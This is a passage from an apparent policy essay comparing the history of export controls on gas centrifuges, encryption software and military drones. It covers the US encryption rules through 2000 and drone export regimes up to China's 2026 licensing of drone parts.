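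In a paper quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp attributes the change to states' own capabilities, which grew while the technology for making nuclear weapons stayed static. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* similarly observes that precision manufacturing has spread to ever more countries. Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the window stayed open for between ten and thirty years after the secrecy agreement. By the previous section's calculation, the windows for controlling computers at fixed speeds had less than three years left in 1995.

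These histories can also be used to check the forecast that worried officials in 1960. In it, Union Carbide divided countries into three classes and estimated how soon each could produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. When it revised the estimates in 1964, it separated countries that knew something of American progress from those that did not.

| Class of country | Examples given in 1960 | 1960 forecast | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with such knowledge |
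|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with an industrial country's help | not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

Secrecy delayed an industrial country by an estimated three years and an intermediate one by about two, based on the difference between the last two columns.

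For industrial countries, the forecast looks reasonable, or a little cautious. Union Carbide's five years covered everything up to a plant that could make bomb material, whereas Kemp's 25 months end when a design is ready for the factory. That would leave almost three years to build and run the plant.

The forecast was much too short for the poorer countries that later tried. As Hymans (2013) recounts in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Libya had made almost no progress when it gave up in 2003, and inspectors found much of its equipment still in packing crates. Iran began in the mid-1980s, and in January 2013 Israeli intelligence thought it could not have a bomb before 2015 or 2016.

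Those cases expose a weakness in Kemp's evidence. His twenty countries all succeeded, so their average time is a poor guide to the chance of success. Many of them, including Japan, Sweden and the Netherlands, also already had strong industries. China and India show that a poor country could succeed in the 1960s and 1970s, but they had large scientific establishments. Kemp's data are good evidence that the basic machine stopped being a serious obstacle for competent engineers, but weaker evidence that nearly every government can assemble such engineers and let them work.

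### Why so few bombs followed

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, doubts that most governments can. He counted seventeen projects in which a country's leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about seventeen years. If technical difficulty decided the outcome, the later projects should have been quicker.

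Hymans blames management for the slowdown. Lack of money does not explain it, because the countries that failed were richer per head at the start than those that succeeded. In many developing countries a ruler can overrule his scientists at will, and he is most tempted to do so when he badly wants the bomb. China avoided this because Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of its project, shielded his experts from political interference, and it tested a weapon nine years after it started. In Iraq, distrustful and domineering leaders wore down an initially enthusiastic team.

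Skilled people can also leave. Yugoslavia's ruler, Tito, ordered his scientists to build a bomb after many of them had trained in Western laboratories. Thousands of the country's scientists and engineers moved to the West, and the programme withered. Hymans uses this case to argue against strict scientific secrecy, because the openness that helped Khan also gave other specialists better options than building weapons.

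His figures also have a weakness, because they count a project as unsuccessful once a government shuts it down, whether its engineers were failing or its leaders had yielded to pressure. Kemp accepts that poor organisation stopped Libya and possibly Iraq, but expects it to matter for only a small group of countries in future. The two also measure different things, since a country can master the centrifuge and still fail at the much larger job of producing a weapon.

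Kemp observes that outsiders learned of most weapons programmes early but missed most centrifuge programmes. Inspectors found out about Iraq's only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran's had run secretly for more than fifteen years before non-government sources exposed it in August 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Both were still discovered before they produced a bomb, largely because they had progressed so slowly. A well-run project of the kind Kemp describes would have left much less time to discover it.

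Iran's nuclear programme is now harder to observe than it was before it drew the world's attention. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had planned to visit a fourth plant, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency told its members on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes further strikes on nuclear facilities during a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. Iran has let no inspectors back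 into the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for.

### Changing what governments want

Most of the measures described so far belong to supply-side nonproliferation, which tries to keep governments from getting the means to make a bomb. Demand-side nonproliferation tries to make them not want one, using tools such as security guarantees, trade, the threat of sanctions and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons. Kemp wants policy to shift towards the demand side. He would keep export controls because they still hinder work on more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and make things harder for badly organised programmes.

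Richard Cleary, who studied American diplomacy towards Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan for Sokolski's volume, similarly concludes that intervening before a technology changed hands sometimes worked and bought time for a more lasting solution. But it could not replace that solution when a government was determined to acquire the technology, as Pakistan's and Brazil's were. Demand-side policy also has drawbacks. To restrain South Korea in the 1970s, Washington had to put the two countries' security relationship at risk. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment in exchange for nuclear cooperation, but by 2012 the United States had decided not to insist on the same terms from everyone, partly because it wanted good relations with countries such as Vietnam.

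Persuasion has nevertheless worked better than the technology alone would suggest. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, wrote in 2014 that only nine countries were known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which most states renounce nuclear weapons. By his count, all but Iraq and Syria chose, or were persuaded, to stop well short of a weapon. He attributes this to the treaty's members seeing a mutual benefit in restraint. Hymans gives the treaty less credit, because its inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun long before.

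Once the window closed, many more states could therefore build nuclear weapons than did. Kemp lists eight countries that sought centrifuges for military purposes: Pakistan, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Iran, South Africa, Syria and North Korea. Only Pakistan used them to build its first bomb. South Africa and North Korea built theirs by other methods, and none of the other five is known to have built a weapon. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and went no further. Kemp told MIT News that most capable states seem content to keep the option, because they would lose valuable alliances and trade if they built a bomb. If one of them decided to build one, refusing to sell it a basic centrifuge would no longer do much to stop it.

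## Encryption: controlling something that can be copied

A government that wants centrifuges still needs engineers, workshops and a year or two of trial and error. Encryption software also takes skill to write, but anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing and send it abroad over a telephone line. The United States nonetheless restricted encryption exports for about fifty years.

Strong encryption stayed rare in everyday products for about twenty years after the methods became public, partly because of the controls. Even so, many people now regard that effort as a simple failure. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, gives the usual lesson that such controls struggle against software that people can copy and share at almost no cost, as they can an AI model's weights.

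### Key length and the cost of a search

Encryption uses a procedure called a cipher to scramble a message with a key, which is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. The recipient needs the key to unscramble the message. If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find.

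Extra key bits add almost no work for the sender, which made a limit on key length much harder to adjust than a limit on computer speed. When officials doubled the permitted speed, buyers got machines twice as fast, but allowing sixteen more bits would multiply the work of the officials' own codebreakers by 65,536.

A limit on key length also works only while the government can search more keys than everyone else can, and cheaper computing erodes that advantage. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress ordered, describes two early demonstrations. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The following January an MIT student also found one in eight days, using a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.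 A year later somebody needed only three and a half hours, according to *Encryption Technology*, a Congressional Research Service briefing. By then a 40-bit key offered little protection against a well-equipped amateur, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

### The methods become public

After the Second World War, governments were almost the only buyers of encryption. The State Department put all of it on the munitions list, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. Exporters needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. The law did not require officials to ask whether that customer could buy the same thing elsewhere.

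Two developments in the 1970s ended the near-monopoly. IBM designed a cipher with a 128-bit key, then shortened the key to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA. The government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Meanwhile, academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

The NSA tried to contain encryption research. One of its employees warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency also put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then lifted it. From 1980 researchers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication, and the National Research Council found that the agency asked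 for few changes.

### Control through products

In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau argue that officials lost control of research but kept control of deployment. They point out that Congress never limited the use of encryption inside the United States, and that the government never seriously asked it to. Export rules had much the same effect as a domestic limit.

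Their explanation starts with the typical American computer company, which made more than half its sales abroad and so needed products it could export. It could have sold a stronger version at home, but two versions cost more to market and support, and foreign customers would have realized that theirs was the weaker one. Buyers could not easily add security afterwards, because it works well only when engineers build it in from the start. Most companies therefore sold the weak, exportable version everywhere.

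In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that products using two of RSA's ciphers would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for that limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could already get much stronger encryption for financial transactions, because the government wanted to protect the world's financial system.

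Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could crack a 40-bit key in a month or so. That looks too fast, since four years later the MIT student's $83,000 machine would have needed fifteen days to try every key. But even weak encryption could hamper the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encrypted messages stand out while they are rare, but recording them all fills the interceptor's disks once many people encrypt.

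The National Research Council describes how the limit affected American users. Netscape, whose browser was then among the most popular, sold a boxed version with 128-bit encryption in the United States. Its free download had to use weak encryption because foreigners could get it too, but many more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module, but the council expected many would not.

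These are examples of control through defaults, the settings a manufacturer chooses before shipping a product. The National Research Council notes that users can usually change a default, but most never do. Officials understood how much depended on the finished product, and they claimed control even over software that contained no encryption if it had a built-in way for users to add some. The ciphers had become freely available, but a few American companies remained the chokepoint for putting them into products that ordinary people used.

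### PGP, Clipper and the Bernstein case

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, went around those companies. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it spread over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect the case was dropped because MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. The book's typeface made the code easy to scan back into a working file. The government never challenged the book, perhaps because it expected to lose an argument about freedom of the press.

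Officials also tried to supply a default of their own. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES. The following April the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which used a secret 80-bit cipher. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so investigators with legal authority could listen in. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994 as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few others wanted it. A default works when people get it without having to choose it, but buyers had to choose Clipper, knowing that the government held the keys.

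Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for both the academic paper and the program. He sued to challenge the rules, and the department then dropped the requirement for the paper but not for the program.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licence requirement restrained speech before publication. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadline for a final decision. The judges also described an odd distinction in the regulations, which covered source code on a floppy disk but not the same text in print. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool, and that most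 people who exported it wanted to protect their communications rather than express anything.

While the case was under way, in late 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce would normally have had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but the president's order exempted encryption from that test. He declared that exports could harm national security even where such products were on sale abroad, and that officials could not discuss the evidence publicly without revealing secrets.

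### The machine that broke DES

The Commerce Department's new rules allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. It was now urgent to know how strong 56-bit encryption was. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, officials claimed that even a network of computers costing millions of dollars would need months to decrypt one DES message.

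To test the claim, EFF built a machine that connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of chips designed solely to test DES keys. According to Rambus' *des key search*, the work took less than a year and cost under $250,000, mostly for one-time research and design. A second machine would therefore have been much cheaper. In July 1998 the machine won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. The previous record was 39 days. The following January, EFF (1999) announced that the same machine and a worldwide team of volunteers had found another key in nearly 23 hours.

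EFF's figures show that the extra sixteen bits had added little safety. Its machine tried about a quarter of all possible keys in 56 hours and could have tried every one in nine and a half days. The MIT student's computer had tested about 10 keys a second for each dollar of its price, while EFF's tested at least 350,000, a 35,000-fold improvement and enough to offset about fifteen bits of key length. The comparison is rough because the two machines attacked different ciphers. Most of the gain came from using specialised chips, but anyone with a quarter of a million dollars could now do the same.

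Trying every 128-bit key at 88 billion keys a second would still take more than a hundred billion billion years. Customers could move to 128 bits at almost no extra cost, so a government that gave up the 56-bit limit had no obvious next limit to defend. The table, drawn from Diffie and Landau and the Congressional Research Service, shows how the rules changed.

| Date | What companies could readily export |
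|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with approved ciphers and keys of up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | 56 bits, with a promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998, announced | 56 bits, without the promise |
| January 2000 | Any key length to most buyers, after a technical review |

Diffie and Landau call the 1998 change "too little, too late", since users around the world had come to expect 128 bits.

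### Whether the controls were futile

Critics had long said the policy was pointless. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that anyone abroad could download strong encryption free from websites outside American jurisdiction. In a 1997 survey, the security company Trusted Information Systems counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries.

The National Research Council had examined an earlier version of that survey and was less impressed. Most of the products only encrypted, so people had to find them, install them and remember to use them. The company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. Some of the manuals revealed serious weaknesses. One British product, for example, accepted a one-character key. The council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better. But it cited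 a government study that had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

On this evidence, the controls failed against major powers, which designed their own ciphers, and against determined groups, which could download PGP. Neither depended on encryption in commercial software such as Microsoft's. But for a time the controls helped to keep most ordinary traffic unencrypted, which was valuable to an agency that sifted huge numbers of messages. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal study of the government's plans for holding keys, similarly concludes that export control probably slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

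It is harder to say how much the export rules slowed the spread of encryption. The National Research Council noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, and thought a lack of interest in security was probably part of the cause. Comparing the American and foreign markets can't isolate the effect of the rules, because they also weakened products sold in the United States. Even after the rules changed, Diffie and Landau wrote that only a minuscule share of the world's communications was encrypted, and they gave technical difficulty and weak demand as further reasons.

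Diffie and Landau nevertheless conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Diffie had supported Bernstein in court, so he had no wish to exaggerate the controls' success, though as a critic he also had reason to stress the damage they did at home. The forty years include a long period when hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption. The real test began in 1977, when DES gave the public a strong cipher. It lasted about 22 years, until the rules of January 2000, and by Diffie and Landau's reckoning the policy was failing for the last ten.

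### Why the government gave way

The best-known causes are technical. The internet made copying easy, and EFF's machine discredited 56-bit keys. Diffie and Landau add open-source software, which volunteers in many countries write together and give away. Export officials were used to dealing with a manufacturer that owned a finished product, but open-source software had no such manufacturer. Access to the source code also made it far easier for foreign programmers to add encryption to an American program exported without it.

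But strong code had been available for years before the government yielded, so technology alone does not explain the timing. Commercial pressure grew in the second half of the 1990s as companies began to do business on the web. Industry warned of heavy losses, and one 1998 study estimated the cost to the American economy at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough for them only if its makers could sell secure products abroad.

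The size of the commercial damage is uncertain. Lewis writes in *H200*, an essay against controls on AI chips, that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended, and that American companies then came to dominate internet software. But the National Research Council found in 1996 that foreign suppliers had not yet filled the gap, though this may have changed by 1999. Bernstein, on the cr.yp.to blog (2024), questions a similar claim about online commerce. He asks why anyone should credit encryption policy for Amazon's growth before and after 1999 when customers liked a convenient shop with good prices.

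Legal pressure came from Congress and the courts. A House bill to loosen the controls had 258 co-sponsors, a majority, but fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Diffie and Landau say it had passed five committees and was on its way to a vote when Vice President Gore announced new rules on 16 September 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* shows that two of the committees had rewritten the bill to allow strict controls, so its prospects were less clear than Diffie and Landau's account suggests. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

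Bernstein's victory never became a lasting precedent. Two weeks after Gore's announcement, the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new rules took effect before the case was resolved, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code. The lawsuit probably did more to shape the rules for source code than to cause the wider retreat. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a new law and a possible Supreme Court defeat, and kept the power to tighten the rules again.

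### What stayed controlled

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies export encryption of any key length to almost any private buyer after a technical review. They could also export retail products, such as web browsers, to governments. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy.

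The bureau kept control over sales where the sellers were still identifiable and the buyers were important. Companies needed a licence to sell non-retail products to most foreign governments, and the retail category excluded equipment for large networks, such as high-end routers. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because national communications systems were the NSA's main targets. The embargo also remained in place for seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea.

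Europe soon forced the United States to loosen its controls further. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to several close partners. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) treats that decision as the practical end of the old system. The United States followed in July, and from October its companies could sell almost any encryption product to any buyer in the EU and eight other countries as soon as they had notified the bureau.

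Licensing had by then become mostly a way to monitor exports. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, officials handled 1,094 applications in fiscal year 2000, approved 842, denied nine and returned the rest without a decision. The bureau still maintained that controls could be "very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Senator Judd Gregg called for new restrictions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but neither the White House nor other members of Congress supported him (Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*).

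The weak encryption of the 1990s remained a security problem after the rules that required it ended. To communicate with exported software, programmers had given web browsers and servers "export-grade" modes with deliberately short keys, and many systems still had those modes in 2015, fifteen years after the United States stopped requiring weak keys. That year, security researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and servers into using an export-grade mode, then break the encryption and read the traffic, including that of Americans.

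## Drones: from restricted aircraft to consumer parts

A drone has to be built in a factory or workshop, while an encryption program can simply be copied, so a government that controls the suppliers can hope to keep drones from a buyer. The United States and its partners tried this with large drones from 1987, and for a long time few other countries had armed ones. Then China and Turkey began to sell their own. Small drones spread separately, out of the market for hobby and commercial aircraft. Ukraine alone now makes about ten million drones a year. Russia's drones depend heavily on Chinese parts, and in 2026 China tightened its licensing of those exports.

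### A missile agreement that covered aircraft

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among governments to limit exports of missiles and related technology. Five Western governments began negotiating it in 1983, Canada and Japan joined them, and the seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987. According to NTI, a nonproliferation group, the seven governments defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

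The regime applies the same threshold to drones, armed or not. Those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres fall into Category I, the most sensitive class. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that members should refuse to export these drones, whatever the buyer's purpose, except on "rare occasions". Members may never export factories for making them. Drones that fly as far with a lighter load fall into Category II, where members have more discretion. The regime exempts crewed aircraft.

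The wording made some sense in 1987, because a pilotless aircraft on a one-way trip can do the work of a cruise missile. Fortune (2013) called a large drone "a cruise missile that comes back". But by then air forces were using drones such as the American Predator and Reaper much as they used crewed aircraft, keeping them over an area for hours and then landing them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz thought governments should exempt such drones as they exempt crewed aircraft. Horowitz (2017) warned that a regime that claimed to control drones while clearly failing to would lose credibility on missiles too.

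The regime now has 35 members, who apply its guidelines voluntarily. China is not a member, although it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, written when the regime had 34 members, also listed Iran and Israel as non-members. The essay nevertheless concluded that armed drones were not spreading rampantly, because only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had developed advanced ones without help.

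### China and Turkey find buyers

According to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another eighteen countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and eleven of those bought them from China. The United States exported armed drones to one country in those years.

According to Al Majalla's reprint of the article, China maintained that its export models fell just below Category I, but the Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name China as a Category I exporter. If China's account is right, the Category I missile threshold showed manufacturers what they could sell freely, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys had done.

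Some of the early Chinese aircraft seem to have been poor substitutes, so a refused buyer could not always get comparable quality from China. Jordan acquired six in 2016, was reportedly unhappy with them and put them up for sale. In 2019 a US military report suggested that only one of Iraq's was still working. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, includes both cases in its country-by-country list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance, the class that includes the Reaper.

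Turkey offered a better deal. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, puts the price of Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 at about $5 million, against an estimated $20 million for a Reaper. Morocco ordered thirteen TB2s for $70 million, or about $5.4 million each. Complete packages cost more. Poland paid $270 million for 24, or about $11 million each, including ground stations, missiles and training.

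The TB2 also had a combat record in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and Turkey delivered it quickly. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey accounted for 65 percent of these sales, China for 26 percent and the United States for 8 percent.

The table shows how many countries had such aircraft. The small drop after 2019 comes from switching between two lists with different criteria.

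| Date | Countries with armed drones | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| End of 2019 | 21 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Start of 2021 | 20 | Drone Wars UK |
| May 2022 | 26 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2023 | 34 | Drone Wars UK |
| End of 2023 | 43 | Drone Wars UK |
| November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

Twenty-four countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

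The United States lost influence as well as sales. An American seller can cut off spare parts and ammunition if a buyer misuses a weapon, but China attaches no such conditions, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) pointed out. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts 247 American drones in Africa, only 29 of which arrived after 2020, alongside 587 Chinese and 291 Turkish ones. Human rights groups and local media have reported serious civilian casualties from strikes by eleven of the seventeen African states that fly large armed drones, according to Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*.

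Turkey may have gained some of that influence, because many buyers still need help after the sale. Its main drone maker, Baykar, maintains fleets around the world. The force that controls eastern Libya is not known to have the expertise to fly its drones, so contractors probably fly them. Chad's Turkish drones appear to have satellite antennas, which would let crews in the capital fly them over the far north. Whoever runs the satellite link could in principle cut it off.

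### Washington changes its reading of the rules

The Obama administration tried to replace national restraint with a common standard. In 2016, 53 countries supported the idea of rules for drone exports, but the talks produced nothing and China never took part, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Starting in 2017, the Trump administration sent the other members of the missile regime a series of proposals to relax its limits on slower drones.

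In July 2020, after years of lobbying by American manufacturers, the United States unilaterally decided to treat certain Category I drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which removed the presumption that it would refuse to sell them (Kimball, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). President Biden kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way to selling Saudi Arabia more than a hundred Reapers.

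American critics of the regime say it created the competition. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air-power think tank, argued that China was exploiting American restraint for commercial and political gain, and CNAS blames the regime for the rise of Chinese and Turkish suppliers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fit this account. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* reports that both turned to China after the United States declined to supply them, then to Turkey as relations improved.

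But CNAS also found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after the 2020 change, which suggests that the missile rules were not the main obstacle. The Emirates' experience points to another cause. Washington approved its purchase of armed Reapers in July 2020, but the Biden administration paused the sale, and the Emirates is still asking for them. In the meantime it has received twenty TB2s and at least two of Baykar's larger Akinci drones. Turkey's lower price would also have attracted buyers under any reading of the regime.

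In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that an exception for drones could also weaken missile control by helping to justify a later exception for conventionally armed missiles.

### What the restraint delayed

The United States carried out its first strike with an armed Predator in November 2001. Almost ten years later, only two other countries had armed drones, partly because exporters held back sales and countries that could not buy a large drone had trouble building one. India gave up on its own drone in January 2024 after more than a decade of work, and Indonesia cancelled its project in 2022 after at least seven years. Refusing to sell could therefore delay a buyer until it found a willing seller, which Saudi Arabia did in 2014 and the Emirates did by 2015.

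India waited longer. It sought armed American drones for many years, signed a contract in October 2024 and expects delivery in 2029, though a trade dispute has put that in doubt. Washington was eventually willing to supply India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which means much of the delay affected friendly countries.

It is harder to say whether the delay served the regime's purpose of keeping governments from delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some experts feared that a buyer would turn a large drone into a cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether any country has tried, and notes that two studies by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, played down the risk. The regime may have prevented a conversion that few governments wanted to attempt.

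Large armed drones have recently spread more slowly. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2023, the number of countries with them was doubling about every 2.7 years. At the pace since then, doubling would take about nine years. Drone Wars UK suggests three possible reasons, none of which is export controls: Baykar cannot build and maintain drones fast enough, most countries that want and can afford them already have them, or governments are waiting to see whether cheaper one-way drones are a better purchase.

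### Small drones by the million

The war in Ukraine made those cheaper weapons familiar. A one-way attack drone flies to a distant target and destroys itself there. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. Soldiers also use commercial quadcopters, four-rotor machines sold for filming and inspection.

Iran supplied the best-known one-way model, the Shahed. CNAS's list of recipients of Iranian one-way drones includes Russia, Tajikistan and the armed groups Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Russia now assembles Shaheds itself in Tatarstan. The United States has also copied the design, at a price of $35,000 each, according to the encyclopedia article *Drone warfare*. The estimated price of one Reaper would buy about 570 of these copies.

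In July 2026 President Zelensky said Ukraine was making ten million drones a year and set a target of twenty million. Sceptics had doubted his first pledge of one million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Most of the drones are FPVs. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives an estimate of eight to nine million for 2026. Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

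Figures for Russian production are harder to find. Caithness Business' *The Drone War*, a secondary source, says Russia launched more than 6,500 one-way attack drones in March 2026, or about 210 a day.

Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate their output, but even half of Zelensky's figure, five million drones a year, would be far too many for a system that tracks individual units. It would also be well past the National Academies' mark of a million units for a commodity. By contrast, China delivered 220 military drones to sixteen countries in about a decade, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. Ukraine would make that many drones, though mostly much smaller ones, in under twelve minutes at a rate of ten million a year.

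Goxho (2026) observes that cheap drones have also reached armed groups and states that previously had none. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed military drones. This is more than twice the count for large armed drones, presumably because the Centre's figure includes smaller weapons.

Small drones have faced almost no controls, but the United States did restrict exports of civilian drones that could fly out of the operator's sight, stay up for at least thirty minutes and remain stable in strong gusts. The law firm Steptoe says that this covered most drones on the commercial market. American exporters needed a licence to send them to almost any country, but a Chinese manufacturer could sell similar drones without US permission.

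The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) began to dismantle the rule in January. Exporters could now send drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence. The bureau cited "broad foreign availability" and wrote that consumers could buy, for much less money than before, capabilities that had once given armies an advantage. It expected these and other changes to save only thirty licence applications a year, which suggests that the old rule had hardly affected the worldwide trade.

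In August the bureau raised the limit to three hours for most destinations to catch up with what was already on sale, as officials had done with supercomputers. They kept tighter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation equipment, because a buyer could remove the device from a cheap aircraft. Those devices may still have few enough makers to control.

### China's hold on the parts

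Mass production has not made every supplier replaceable. Russia's Shahed factory in Tatarstan uses Chinese engines, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). The newspaper cites a Bloomberg report that Russia gets nearly 90 percent of its critical sanctioned technology through China, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Those figures come from unnamed people describing unpublished data, and they cover more than drones. If they are right, Western sanctions have left Russia more dependent on China without cutting off its supply.

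China has begun to use its position in the drone supply chain to control exports. On 5 August 2026 it announced rigorous case-by-case reviews of drones and key components bound for the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). In October it published wider rules covering all destinations, which took effect on 18 November. Exporters now need licences for specified autopilots, engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors.

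The Chinese rules for complete aircraft set the same three-hour endurance threshold that Washington had adopted in August. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, explains that companies can export drones with shorter endurance under a simpler procedure because farmers and power companies now use them widely. China, too, no longer closely controls common models and concentrates on more capable ones.

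The rules may not reduce Russia's supply much. Vivdych (2026) stresses in *Licensed, not banned* that they require a licence and do not ban the sale. A Chinese spokesperson promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, who had already given Beijing details of the parts and their Chinese makers, welcomed the change but said some critical components were still uncontrolled. China could restrict Russia's supply more than any Western government can, but it has not yet shown that it wants to.

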